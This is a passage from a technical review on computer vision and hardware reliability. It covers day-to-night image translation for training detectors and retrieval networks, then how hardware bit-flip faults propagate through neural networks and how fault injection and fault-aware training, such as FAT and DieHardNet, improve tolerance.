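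The alterations thus added 0.6 points in one method and 7.1 in the other. 2PCNet may have gained less partly because it had already reached 45.2 without them, which left fewer errors for NightAug to correct. Imitating night may be unnecessary when real night images are available. *Adversarial Defense Teacher for Cross-Domain Object Detection under Poor Visibility Conditions* (2024) adapts a detector to BDD100K's unlabelled night images with general augmentations, and reports a score 1.3% above the night-trained reference.

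### Learned translation from day to night

Unlike a pixel formula, a converter such as CycleGAN can turn on street lamps and blacken the sky. It trains alongside a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish the converter's output from real night photographs. The converter learns to produce pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. Training the two networks requires night photographs, but these need no labels.

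The discriminator only judges whether a picture looks like night, so it does not ensure that a pedestrian stays in place. CycleGAN helps by requiring that a picture converted to night and back roughly match the original, but George, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*, point out that small objects can still move, change or disappear. AugGAN, an earlier converter for vehicle detection, was designed to preserve the structure of the scene and its objects.

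Mohwald and colleagues preserve the picture's structure by comparing edges. They run an edge detector on the day picture and its night version, and penalize the converter for any difference. The edge detector also needs training, since a standard one misses edges in the dark. This converter trained in 21 hours, compared with 102 for CycleGAN.

They then used the converters to train retrieval networks, which turn each photograph into a list of numbers. Training makes these lists more similar for photographs of the same place and less similar for photographs of different places. In a quarter of the training examples, they converted one photograph to night. On Tokyo 24/7, which shows 375 scenes by day, at sunset and at night, training with the edge-based converter raised one network's score from about 79 to 88. With the same additional settings for both, a network trained with artificial night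 images scored 88.8, and one trained with real pairs of day and night photographs scored 87.7. Mohwald and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of the artificial images, because people photograph far fewer places at night. Adding the real pairs to CycleGAN's images did not improve the score, which was 90.2 without them and 88.6 or 90.1 with them, depending on the proportion.

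Converting the night photographs to day before the search worked much worse than converting the training images, with scores of 39 and 52 for two converters. Sun and colleagues point out that converting the training images also adds no computation once the network is in use.

Some of the converted pictures that helped retrieval look quite abstract. Retrieval probably tolerates this because the label covers the whole photograph, so two pictures still show the same building if the converter adds a lamp to one of them. In object detection, each label is a box in a particular place. If a pedestrian disappears into the dark, the box remains, and the detector learns to find a pedestrian in an empty patch of road. The detector also learns to ignore traffic lights if the converter adds one without a box. *Seeing Objects in dark with Continual Contrastive Learning* (2021) warned that such artefacts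 would mislead a detector.

*Bridging Day and Night* tests day-to-night converters on BDD100K, using the stricter score. A detector trained on day images scored 13.75 overall and 8.28 on traffic lights. Adding CycleGAN's night images to the training set lowered these scores to 13.16 and 4.60. All ten existing converters in the comparison lowered the traffic-light score, including those that raised the average. Yuan and colleagues' results fit this pattern. With CycleGAN images, their detector scored 43.2 overall, about 2 points above Kennerley and colleagues' day-trained detector, but only 33.0 on traffic lights, compared with 41.0 for the day-trained one.

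*Bridging Day and Night* reduces the problem by training a second part of the discriminator to mark pixels that look like cars, traffic lights or other labelled classes. The converter is penalised for producing such pixels outside the labelled boxes, and another part of the loss makes the features of these pixels less like those of real night-time objects. These two measures raised the detector's average from 14.11 to 17.40, close to the 17.86 of a detector trained on real night images. The score for traffic lights was still only 8.55, barely better than with day training and well below the night-trained detector's 11.93.

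This converter's result shows that invented objects cause much of the harm, but not that artificial images can replace labelled night images, because the converter learns what objects look like at night from such images.

Smaller experiments give similar reasons for caution. Bang, Lee and Kang (2021), in *Image-to-Image Translation-based Data Augmentation for Robust EV Charging Inlet Detection*, trained detectors to find the charging sockets of electric cars without labelled outdoor night images. Their best detector scored 61.5 without converted images and 60.4 with images from ForkGAN, an existing day–night converter. Their own converter lets the user set brightness, contrast and colour saturation, and random settings raised the score to 62.0. Matching the settings to the unlabelled validation and test images raised it only to 62.5. Combining the random settings with random scaling and cropping,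 a simpler method, raised it to 63.0.

*Enhancing Nighttime Vehicle Detection with Day-to-Night Style Transfer and Labeling-Free Augmentation* (2024) reports better vehicle detection after training on converted images. It also reports that its datasets are small and that its driving simulator does not reproduce real headlight glare well.

### Diffusion augmentation for pedestrians

George and colleagues built their converter from a diffusion model, an image generator that learned to produce pictures by removing noise from them. They started with a large pre-trained model, SDXL-Turbo, and trained a small set of additional weights on street scenes from EuroCity Persons, a collection from 31 European cities. Several penalties guide the training:

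- A discriminator compares the converted images with real night images.
- DINOv2, a pre-trained vision model, compares small patches of the day picture and its night version, so that each patch keeps its content and its relation to the others.
- A pedestrian detector with fixed weights searches the converted image, and the converter pays a penalty if pedestrians no longer match their original boxes.
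- When the input is already a night image, the converter has to return it almost unchanged.

George and colleagues tested the converted images on two detectors: Pedestron, a pedestrian detector that first proposes regions and then examines them, and YOLO26, which detects many kinds of object in one pass. Both had already been trained on labelled day images. They then trained each detector further on 4,266 converted images, on mixtures of converted and real night images, or on the full set of 4,000 real night images.

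The score is the log-average miss rate. A detector misses fewer pedestrians if it accepts weaker evidence, but then it raises more false alarms. The miss rate is therefore measured at nine levels between 0.01 and 1 false alarm per image, and the score is the geometric mean of the nine values. Lower is better. These are the results for all pedestrians:

| Further training | Test images | Pedestron (%) | YOLO26 (%) |
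|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day | 14 | 15 |
| None | Night | 20 | 19 |
| 4,266 converted images | Night | 16 | 18 |
| Converted images and about 213 real ones | Night | 15 | 17 |
| Converted images and about 427 real ones | Night | 15 | not given |
| Converted images and about 853 real ones | Night | 14 | not given |
| 4,000 real night images | Night | 14 | 16 |

Training on converted images alone closed 4 points of the 6-point gap between day training and full night training for Pedestron, but only 1 point of the 3-point gap for YOLO26. Increasing the number of real images in the mixture beyond 213 brought YOLO26 little or no improvement, so it stayed a point behind full night training.

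Pedestron also only partly matches full night training. With 853 real images, it misses 14% of all pedestrians and 11% of small ones, the same as the night-trained version. It misses 23% of partly hidden pedestrians, compared with 22%, and 8% of the easier "reasonable" group, compared with 7%. George and colleagues report most scores as whole numbers, so one-point differences are uncertain.

Two other diffusion converters made detection worse when used on their own. After training on images from CycleGAN-Turbo, both detectors missed 21%. With InstructPix2Pix, which edits images by following written instructions, Pedestron missed 37% and YOLO26 29%. The comparison favours the new converter, because George and colleagues trained it on EuroCity Persons but used the other two with their default settings. InstructPix2Pix also shrank the images from 1,920 by 1,024 pixels to 576 by 320, which must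 have removed much of the detail in small pedestrians.

The penalties mattered more for YOLO26 than for Pedestron. Without the check by the fixed pedestrian detector, YOLO26's miss rate rose from 18% to 19.8%, worse than with no converted images, while Pedestron's stayed at 16%. Removing the rule about unchanged night images raised the miss rate to 21.9% for YOLO26 and 17% for Pedestron.

Resembling night images was not enough to make a converted image useful. George and colleagues measured the distance between sets of images using features from a YOLO detector. The distance was 34.8 between real day and real night images, 11.3 between converted and real night images, and 5.6 between two separate sets of real night images. If 5.6 is the lowest realistic distance, conversion removed about 80% of the excess, but it closed a smaller share of the detection gap for both detectors.

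### How many real night images do the artificial ones replace?

Pedestron reached the same overall miss rate with 853 real night images and 4,266 converted ones as with 4,000 real night images. By the simplest count, the converted images would have replaced about 3,150 labelled night images, or nearly four fifths of the 4,000.

That is probably too generous. George and colleagues did not train a detector on the 853 real images alone, but their results with the weaker converters suggest that a few hundred real images help a lot by themselves. Training with CycleGAN-Turbo's images raised Pedestron's miss rate from 20% to 21%, but adding the 853 real images lowered it to 16%. The real images evidently brought most of that improvement. If they could reach about 16% without any converted images, the better converter would add about 2 points, and it would replace however many more real images would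 be needed to gain those 2 points.

Some of the gain may also have come from new scenes rather than darkness, because the converted images came from EuroCity Persons' daytime validation set and contained scenes and pedestrians that the detectors had not seen. Training on the same images without converting them would have separated the two effects. The other converters used the same scenes and gave poor results, which suggests that new scenes alone do not guarantee an improvement.

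The method also needs real night photographs to train the converter. It mainly saves labelling work, which is considerable for night photographs because annotators cannot make out parts of many of them.

### Adapting to unlabelled night images

Engineers with unlabelled night photographs can use them to train a converter or, as 2PCNet does, to train the detector directly. Direct training has done better on BDD100K, where Yuan and colleagues' full method scored 49.4, compared with 43.2 for CycleGAN images and 42.6 for ForkGAN images. Their method used 36,728 labelled day images and 32,998 unlabelled night images.

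Their method outscored a detector trained with labels for both day and night, which reached 47.1. Extra labels are unlikely to hurt performance, so the reference detector probably lacked the augmentations and other training techniques used in the full method. Scores for such reference detectors also vary. Yuan and colleagues' night-trained detector scored 41.7 and Kennerley and colleagues' scored 46.2, although both are Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50. A fairer comparison would give the night labels to the adaptation method too. Without that comparison, results like this show only that adaptation beats ordinary training on labelled night data.

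Adaptation can also do worse than training on day images alone. In Kennerley and colleagues' comparison, Adaptive Teacher, an earlier teacher–student method, scored 38.5, while day training alone scored 41.1. The 9.2-point gain in *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* is over Adaptive Teacher, so it doesn't show how much that method improves on day training alone. Adaptive Teacher uses a common technique, a network that pushes day and night features to look alike. When Kennerley and colleagues added such a network to 2PCNet, its score fell from 46.4 to 44.5. They suspect that the network suppresses features that are useful only at night.

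A small number of night photographs may be enough for some gain. Yuan and colleagues took a detector they had already trained on BDD100K and adapted it to ACDC with 400 unlabelled night images. It scored 39.0, compared with 37.1 for the reference trained with night labels.

### What happens to daytime accuracy

Learned translation has had little effect on daytime performance where researchers measured it. Mohwald and colleagues tested their retrieval networks on photographs of Oxford and Paris, most of them taken by day. For a network based on ResNet-101, training with CycleGAN images and the team's other improvements raised the score on Tokyo 24/7 from 85.0 to 92.0. The Oxford score rose from 65.3 to 66.8, and the Paris score fell from 76.7 to 76.4. The team left three quarters of the training examples unconverted, which probably helped preserve daytime performance.

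Changing the network to ignore lighting reduced daytime performance more. Mohwald and colleagues also tested Lengyel and colleagues' layer, which removes differences in brightness and most of the colour. It raised the Tokyo score to 88.3 without any night images, but lowered the Oxford score to 62.0 and the Paris score to 74.7. The layer had slightly improved daytime accuracy in Lengyel and colleagues' classification test, so its effect on daytime performance depends on the task. Colour may matter more for telling buildings apart than for telling a car from a bicycle.

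With labelled night data, engineers can avoid most of the loss in daytime performance by keeping day images in training. Pavlitska and colleagues' night-trained detectors did much worse on day scenes, but HRNet lost no daytime performance when it trained on Cityscapes and ACDC together. Yuan and colleagues' method and 2PCNet also keep labelled day images throughout training, but their published comparisons cover only night scenes. George and colleagues' detectors are at greater risk of losing daytime performance because their final round of training contains no day images, and their daytime scores were measured before that round.

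## What does a hardware fault do inside a neural network?

A hardware fault changes one or more numbers inside a network, but often leaves the network's answer unchanged. The effect depends on which bits flip, how many numbers change and how later layers process them.

### Causes and rates

Particles cause many transient faults. These particles include neutrons from cosmic rays and alpha particles from traces of radioactive material in the chip (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024, *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation*). Low supply voltage and heat can also change stored values (Beyer, Morozov and colleagues, 2020, *Fault Injectors for TensorFlow*).

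Permanent faults come from defects that escape factory tests, weak spots that fail early in a chip's life, and ageing. Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues explain in *LLM-PRISM* (2026) that some defects only slow a signal down. If the signal arrives too late, the circuit reads the wrong value, but this may happen only at certain voltages, temperatures or clock speeds. Such a fault is intermittent, meaning that its errors come and go even though the damage is permanent.

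The best evidence on how often faults occur comes from companies that train language models on thousands of graphics processors (GPUs). According to Tyagi and colleagues, Meta blamed silent data corruption for six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, and Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta's figure equals one interruption per 144,000 GPU-days, or one about every 400 years for a single GPU. Cavagnero and colleagues' estimate of one neutron-induced error every three to four years is roughly a hundred times higher. But Meta counted only corruption that stopped the job and that engineers traced to its source, so it may have missed many errors.

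Averages also hide differences between machines. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a Meta finding that silent data corruption affected about one machine in 1,000. If most of the affected machines have defects, a few computers produce errors repeatedly while the rest produce hardly any.

Many memories have error-correcting codes, extra bits that let the hardware repair one flipped bit and detect two. Protecting arithmetic circuits takes more hardware. According to *Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs* (2021), they typically need a duplicate circuit so that the two outputs can be compared.

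### How large an error can one bit cause?

Networks often store numbers in 32-bit floating point (FP32), which has one sign bit $s$, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. For ordinary numbers, the value is

$$(-1)^s \times 1.f \times 2^{\,e-127}$$

where $e$ is the exponent bits read as a whole number and $f$ is the fraction bits. The number 0.5 is $1.0 \times 2^{126-127}$, so its exponent bits are 01111110, or 126. If the first of them flips, they become 11111110, or 254, and the value becomes $2^{127}$, about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. If the last fraction bit flips instead, the value changes by only $2^{-24}$, about $6 \times 10^{-8}$.

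The same flip has different effects on different values:

| Value struck | After a flip of the top exponent bit | After a flip of the second exponent bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 0.5 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 1 | infinity | 5.4 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 1.5 | not a number | 8.1 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 3 | 5.9 × 10⁻³⁹ | 5.5 × 10¹⁹ |

An exponent of 255 is reserved for infinity and "not a number" (NaN), the code for an undefined result such as 0/0. Flipping the top exponent bit multiplies an ordinary number below 1 by $2^{128}$ but shrinks a number of 2 or more to nearly zero. Most trained weights are smaller than 1, so the flip makes them much larger, which is the more dangerous error.

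In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) flipped bits one at a time in the weights of 19 image classifiers. In most of the networks, between 40% and 50% of the weights had at least one bit whose flip cut accuracy by more than a tenth. The share is close to half because a positive weight that becomes huge does more damage than a negative one, whose output the next ReLU usually sets to zero. With an activation function that lets negative values through, 99% of the weights had such a bit. These figures describe the worst bit in each weight. If half the weights have one dangerous bit out of 32, a random flip does serious harm about 1.6% of the time.

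The size of the error depends on the number format. The 16-bit format FP16 has five exponent bits, and the same flip turns 0.5 into 32,768. BF16 also uses 16 bits but keeps eight for the exponent, so 0.5 again becomes $2^{127}$. In a signed 8-bit integer, a single flip can change the value by at most 128 steps, which happens when the top bit flips and 3 becomes −125. If each step stands for 0.05, that error is 6.4. In Hong and colleagues' networks for handwritten digits, formats with very few bits reduced the share of vulnerable weights from 50% to 1–2%.

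However, 8-bit hardware still has wider registers. In *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025), Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues simulated a chip that multiplies 8-bit numbers, adds the products in 32-bit registers, and then divides, rounds and clips each sum to 8 bits. Suppose a sum is 5,120 and the chip divides by 256, which gives 20. If a flip adds 8 to the sum, the result still rounds to 20. If a flip adds $2^{30}$, the result exceeds the 8-bit range and the chip clips it to 127. Clipping limits the damage, but flips in the final 32-bit registers still changed up to 30% of classifications, while flips in the 8-bit registers rarely changed any.

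### From the circuit to the feature map

A GPU often computes a convolution by multiplying two matrices:

$$C_{ij} = \sum_k A_{ik} B_{kj}$$

Row $i$ of $A$ holds one patch of the input and column $j$ of $B$ holds one kernel, so $C_{ij}$ is the value of feature map $j$ at position $i$. A fault during the addition corrupts only that value. A fault in the kernel value $B_{kj}$ can corrupt column $j$, which is an entire feature map. A fault in the input value $A_{ik}$ can corrupt row $i$, which is one position in every feature map. *FT-CNN* (2020) concludes by similar reasoning that one fault in a convolution corrupts at most one row or column of blocks in the output.

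Real faults can spread further. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments on GPUs that multiplied matrices and ran image networks while exposed to neutron beams. Most of the faults that corrupted a matrix product left more than one wrong value, in a line, a rectangle or a scattered pattern. The rectangles came from faults in scheduling and synchronisation. A GPU runs calculations in groups of 32, called warps, so one scheduler error can spoil 32 results. These results often lie close together because the GPU divides the matrices into rectangular tiles.

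Error-correcting codes remove many single errors and lines of errors but leave rectangular blocks of errors. On an older GPU, turning the codes on reduced silent data corruption by only 14% to 22% in three networks. In one of them, the YOLOv1 detector, the share of corruptions that were critical rose from 8% to 61%. If these figures are right, critical errors were about six times as frequent with the codes on. Error correction has no obvious way to cause such a rise, so the exact shares may be unreliable.

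Permanent faults also corrupt many values. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated a data-centre GPU down to its logic gates, with one point in the circuit stuck at 0 or 1 in each run. Across 63 small test programs, they recorded about 600 million corrupted values, of which 50.7% were zeros, 1.0% were infinities or NaN, and 48.3% were other wrong numbers. Fewer than 40% of those other numbers differed from the correct value in only one bit, and the flips affected the exponent less often than the fraction. Enormous errors such as $2^{127}$ are therefore possible but unusual, at least for permanent faults.

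The share of zeros may be lower in a working network. Faults in the control circuits often corrupted 20% to 75% of the output of one of the GPU's processor blocks, so a single fault could add many zeros to the count. The output memory also started out full of zeros, so a calculation that never ran left a zero there. In a working network, that memory might hold old results instead.

### How later layers mask or spread the error

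With three-by-three kernels, one wrong value feeds into nine positions in each feature map of the next layer. If that layer has 64 kernels, the fault can reach 576 values. One layer later, it can reach a five-by-five area in every feature map.

Several operations stop errors from spreading. ReLU replaces a large negative value with zero, and a weight of zero cancels any finite error. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small patch, so it discards an error that makes a value smaller, unless the correct value was the largest in its patch. It passes on an error that makes a value too large.

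Batch normalisation can enlarge an error, because it divides by a stored standard deviation and multiplies by a learned scale, $\gamma$. If the standard deviation is 0.1 and $\gamma$ is 1, the error grows tenfold. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues injected 155,000 bit flips into the stored parameters of a network that segments driving scenes, and found that $\gamma$ was the most sensitive. Nearly all its values lay between 0.1 and 2, so flipping the top exponent bit produced an enormous number, an infinity or a NaN.

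The damage from faults in the last layer is closely predictable. This layer adds a constant, called a bias, to the score of each of six classes. If a bit flip makes a positive bias enormous, the network assigns that class to every pixel, so a class that covers 45% of the pixels causes the other 55% to be mislabeled. If a flip makes a negative bias enormous, the network never chooses that class, so for a class that covers 4% of the pixels, only that 4% is mislabeled. Averaged over the six biases, the predicted error was 37% and the measured error was 34%.

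The last layer was also the most critical in Beyer and colleagues' tests on a traffic-sign classifier, since no later layer can mask its errors. In the segmentation network, however, weight errors did more harm in early layers than in later ones, partly because direct connections carry early feature maps to the later layers. The middle layers contributed so little to the output that most errors there had no effect.

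The effect of a fault also depends on the network's margin, the gap between its highest class score and the next. Jonckers and colleagues tested nearly the same small network on two tasks. A bit flip in the most sensitive register changed about 2.5% of classifications on handwritten digits, where accuracy was 98.6%, and about 30% on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 70.8%. They attribute the difference mainly to the CIFAR-10 network's uncertainty, which lets smaller errors change its decision.

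### Infinities and not-a-number values

Infinities and NaN need separate handling because they spread differently from finite errors. Suppose a fault produces $1.7 \times 10^{38}$ and batch normalisation multiplies it by 10. The result exceeds the FP32 maximum of about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, so it becomes infinity. In the next convolution, multiplying infinity by a positive weight gives infinity, and multiplying it by a negative weight gives minus infinity, which ReLU replaces with zero. A weight of zero, which would cancel a finite error, produces NaN, and so does adding infinity to minus infinity.

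Any sum that includes a NaN is itself NaN. ReLU doesn't reliably remove it, since some programs compute $\max(0, \text{NaN})$ as 0 and others as NaN. If a NaN reaches the final scores, every comparison with it is false, so the chosen label may depend on the order in which the program compares the scores.

The danger is greater in training. One NaN makes the mean of its batch NaN, which turns the feature map into NaN for every image in the batch. If a NaN reaches the loss, the next update can turn the weights into NaN. A common safeguard skips the update whenever the loss is infinite or NaN. Tyagi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model, while injecting faults repeatedly throughout the run. When faults occurred in at least 5% of the steps in FP16, crashes were the most common bad outcome without this safeguard, but most of the affected runs recovered with it.

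The check cannot detect finite errors. In the same experiments, 11.0% of the smaller model's FP16 runs finished with clearly changed quality and 16.7% crashed. The figures were 6.3% and 26.9% for BF16, and 0.5% and 41.9% for an 8-bit floating-point format. The safest format therefore depends on whether an engineer prefers a visible crash or a damaged network that appears to work.

### Four levels of fault injection

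Researchers can inject faults at four levels, from the network's own software down to the physical chip:

| Level | What changes | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Weights or feature-map values | Close to normal running | The user has to supply a realistic fault model |
| Machine instruction | Results of instructions on a real GPU | Thousands of faults are practical | Cannot reach schedulers or buffers directly |
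| Circuit simulation | Registers, wires or gates in a model of the chip | Up to 480,000 hours for one matrix test | Requires a detailed chip design |
| Radiation beam | The chip itself | At least a day per network | Does not reveal where the fault began |

Application-level tools work inside the software that runs the network. *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (Gräfe, Sha and colleagues, 2023) describes PyTorchALFI, which extends an earlier tool, PyTorchFI. It attaches a function called a hook to a layer. When the layer finishes, the hook changes a chosen value or bit in its feature map before the next layer receives it. The tool can also change weights before the run. It saves the list of faults so researchers can test two networks against the same ones, and it records infinities and NaN separately. TensorFI and InjectTF2 do similar work for networks written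 in TensorFlow.

NVBitFI works one level lower, on the GPU's machine instructions. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues modified it to corrupt a whole warp and tested YOLOv3, a later detector. A mixture of fault types produced 8.66 times as many critical errors as single-bit flips did in FP32, and 3.53 times as many in FP16. The mixture's critical error rate was close to the one measured in the neutron beam. But they injected faults only on images that had already led to critical errors in the beam, which may have made the two rates look closer than they were.

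A neutron beam exposes a chip to hundreds of millions of times as many neutrons as it receives at sea level, and it strikes every part of the chip. This makes it the most realistic test of radiation faults, although it doesn't reproduce ageing or manufacturing defects.

Training needs far more faults than testing does. With 50,000 images in batches of 128, 200 passes through the training set take about 78,000 steps. One fault per step would be more than twice the 35,000 that Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues injected in their whole study, and an instruction-level tool adds overhead to each step. Their beam caused fewer than one error per 1,000 runs, so 78,000 runs would produce fewer than 80 errors. Circuit simulation is slower still, at 480,000 hours, or about 55 years. An application-level tool only changes some numbers between two layers, and backpropagation can continue as usual.

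Researchers can combine the levels by recording error patterns in slow circuit simulations and replaying them in faster application-level runs. Tyagi and colleagues collected over 6,000 patterns this way and replayed them in 7,664 training runs. But they gave single-bit flips more weight than multi-bit patterns, which is hard to reconcile with Tung and colleagues' finding that single-bit flips are a minority.

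### Choosing which faults to test

Even at the application level, testing every possible fault takes too long. Hong and colleagues estimated 942 days for the weights of VGG16, a classifier with 138 million of them. A random sample is much cheaper. To estimate a failure rate $p$ with a margin of error $m$, a researcher needs about

$$n \approx \frac{t^2\, p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

injections, where $t$ is 2.58 for 99% confidence. With a margin of one percentage point and the worst case of $p = 0.5$, $n$ is about 16,600 for each combination of layer and bit. If the researcher knew that $p$ was near 0.01, about 660 would do.

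Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, get such knowledge from the values themselves. Their method has five steps:

1. Run the network without faults and record how often each value occurs in each layer.
2. For each layer and bit, divide the values into intervals within which flipping that bit causes a similar change.
3. Give each interval a risk score $r$ between 0 and 1, based only on the size of the change.
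4. Distribute the injections in proportion to $W\sqrt{r(1-r)}$, where $W$ is the share of values in the interval.
5. Multiply each interval's measured failure rate by $W$ and add up the results.

Suppose one interval holds 80% of the values and has a risk score of 0.01, while another holds 20% and has a score of 0.5. Out of 1,000 injections, the first gets about 443 and the second 557, because outcomes in the second are harder to predict. If 1% of the faults in the first interval and 60% of those in the second change the network's decision, the estimated failure rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 60%, or 12.8%.

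For feature-map faults in ResNet8, a small classifier, TreeFI needed 34,934 injections and 28 minutes, while an earlier sampling method needed 740,354 injections and 7 hours 13 minutes. Bires and colleagues also tested all 9.4 million possible faults on this network and found that TreeFI's estimates were within the one-point margin and more accurate than the earlier method's. TreeFI reduced the number of injections less for faults in weights, by a factor of 6 to 18, because weights vary less.

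TreeFI depends on sensible risk scores. Of the 88 settings that Bires and colleagues tried, 28 missed the one-point target, mostly those that concentrated the injections on too few intervals. TreeFI also assumes single-bit flips in FP32. In tests by Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues, this fault model underestimated critical errors the most, so a precise TreeFI estimate can still be far below the failure rate on a real GPU.

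## How does training with faults in computed values work, and how much does it help?

In simulation, fault-aware training makes networks considerably more tolerant of faults. But in the experiment that best separates the causes, most of the improvement comes from changes to the network's design, and the training itself adds one to three points. All the successful experiments also limit the size of errors in some way.

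### The error injection layer

In *FAT*, Zahid, Gambardella and colleagues (2020) trained quantised networks for FPGAs, chips whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. In their design, each processing element computes one or more whole feature maps, so a permanent fault in one element can leave an entire feature map stuck at one value. A fault in the link between two layers affects one position in every feature map.

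To imitate these faults, they insert an extra layer after an activation function or a pooling step. In its simplest form, it draws a random number $r_i$ between 0 and 1 for each value $a_i$ and passes on

$$\hat a_i = \begin{cases} \epsilon_i & \text{if } r_i < p \\ a_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $p$ is the injection probability and $\epsilon_i$ is one of the values that the quantised activation can take, each equally likely. One-bit activations can only be −1 or 1, so with $p$ at 5% the layer inserts each of them 2.5% of the time. To imitate a faulty processing element, it draws one random number per feature map, so that the whole map sticks at once. For a faulty link, it draws one number per position and applies it to every feature map.

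During backpropagation, the layer passes back

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a_i} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } r_i < p \\ \dfrac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat a_i} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The zero is the correct derivative. Suppose a unit produces 1 and the injection layer overwrites it with −1. If the unit had produced a slightly different value, the next layer would still have received −1 and the loss would have been the same. Passing the gradient back would adjust the unit's weights for an output it didn't produce. The later layers and the undamaged units still receive gradients, so the network learns to reach the right label without the lost value.

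This is close to dropout, except that the injection layer can insert any value the hardware might produce and leaves the surviving values alone.

Zahid and colleagues tried two schedules. The first kept every injection layer active throughout training, while the second activated only one in each epoch, a single pass through the training set. With $p$ at 5%, accuracy under the worst fault was almost the same for both schedules, 81.3%, but clean accuracy was 82.6% with the first and 85.1% with the second. The first schedule often damages several layers at once, which is harsher than the single fault in the test and probably explains its lower clean accuracy.

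### Results on quantised networks

Zahid and colleagues held each feature map at each possible value in turn and measured accuracy on the whole test set each time. The "worst fault" columns give the lowest accuracy they found. They trained the fault-aware networks on the second schedule, with $p$ at 5%, or 2.5% for ImageNet.

| Network and images | Standard, clean (%) | Standard, worst fault (%) | Fault-aware, clean (%) | Fault-aware, worst fault (%) |
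|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-bit weights and activations, CIFAR-10 | 84.57 | 50.83 | 85.07 | 81.26 |
| 2-bit weights and activations, CIFAR-10 | 88.25 | 67.98 | 88.96 | 86.07 |
| 1-bit weights, 4-bit activations, CIFAR-10 | 89.13 | 80.69 | 89.74 | 88.45 |
| 1-bit weights and activations, traffic signs | 98.11 | 95.89 | 98.70 | 98.00 |
| DoReFa-Net, ImageNet | 54.16 | 22.80 | 54.19 | 49.92 |

The gains are large, but they are measured on the most damaging fault, not a typical one. In the one-bit CIFAR-10 network, the 50.83% figure comes from a feature map stuck at 1 in the second layer. For every other combination of layer and stuck value, the worst accuracy was at least 76%. The standard network already tolerated most faults, and the training removed a few severe weaknesses.

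Protecting against those weaknesses takes a lot of extra hardware. One method is to build three copies of the circuits for the most critical feature maps and use the majority output. To keep the worst-case error of the two-bit network at 13.84%, engineers would have to triplicate 278 feature maps after standard training but only two after fault-aware training.

Clean accuracy also rose slightly in every row, which Zahid and colleagues attribute to a regularising effect, as with other kinds of training noise. With $p$ at 15%, however, the one-bit network's clean accuracy fell to 84.25%, just below that of the standard one.

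In training, matching the shape of the damage seems to matter more than matching the exact values, at least where quantisation keeps all values small. Dropout2D, which sets whole feature maps to zero, did better than fault injection against stuck feature maps on four of five networks, usually by a small margin, even though it inserts only zeros and the test included stuck values as high as 15. Against faults at one position in every feature map, it did worse than fault injection on all three networks tested. In one of them, worst-case accuracy was 64.9% after standard training, 82.5% with Dropout2D and 86.6% with injected faults of that shape.

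### Clipping, layer order and training in DieHardNet

GPUs usually run networks in floating point, where a fault can produce an enormous value. Cavagnero and colleagues dealt with this in 2022 by combining fault-aware training with two changes to the network. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues extended the method in 2025 and named the result DieHardNet. Both teams trained ResNet44, a 44-layer relative of ResNet-18, from scratch on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

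The first change replaces ReLU with ReLU6, which also has an upper limit:

$$\text{ReLU6}(x) = \min(\max(0, x), 6)$$

With values capped at 6, a fault that turns 2 into 1,000 reaches the next layer as 6. The network trains with this limit from the start, so it can adapt its weights to it. The limit of 6 comes from networks for mobile phones. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues cite a study of permanent faults in which it gave the best compromise between accuracy and reliability.

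Clipping suits classifiers better than regression networks, which output a quantity such as a distance. A classifier's answer stays the same as long as the same class scores highest, but a regression network's output depends on the size of its internal values. Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, warn that clipping can be useless or even harmful in regression networks.

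The second change swaps batch normalisation and activation, which usually follow the convolution in that order. DieHardNet applies ReLU6 straight after the convolution and normalises afterwards, so batch normalisation never receives a value above 6. The 2025 version also filters out NaN values, which ReLU6 does not reliably remove.

Fault-aware training then treats each batch of 128 images as follows:

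1. Choose one convolutional or linear layer at random and run the batch as far as that layer.
2. Select 75% of the images, or 96 of them.
3. Draw an error magnitude $m$ at random between 0 and the number of the current epoch.
4. Choose a random block of positions, include each feature map with a probability of 0.3, and multiply the values there by $m$.
5. Run the rest of the network, compute the loss with the correct labels and update the weights.

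Training lasts 100 epochs on 50,000 images and uses 3.75 million corrupted images in total. At the start, the multiplier $m$ is so small that the faults mostly shrink values. By the fiftieth epoch $m$ averages 25, so a value of 0.8 typically becomes 20. Raising $m$ gradually lets the network learn to reject mild errors before training introduces severe ones.

Multiplying a value affects the gradients differently from overwriting it. If $\hat a = m a$, the chain rule gives $\partial \ell / \partial a = m \, \partial \ell / \partial \hat a$, so an error that multiplies a value by 50 also multiplies the gradient at that position by 50. ReLU6 counteracts this when it directly follows the convolution, because its slope is zero above 6. No gradient flows back through values the fault pushes above that limit, as in Zahid and colleagues' layer. The team also capped the overall gradient size.

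### Which faults are worth injecting

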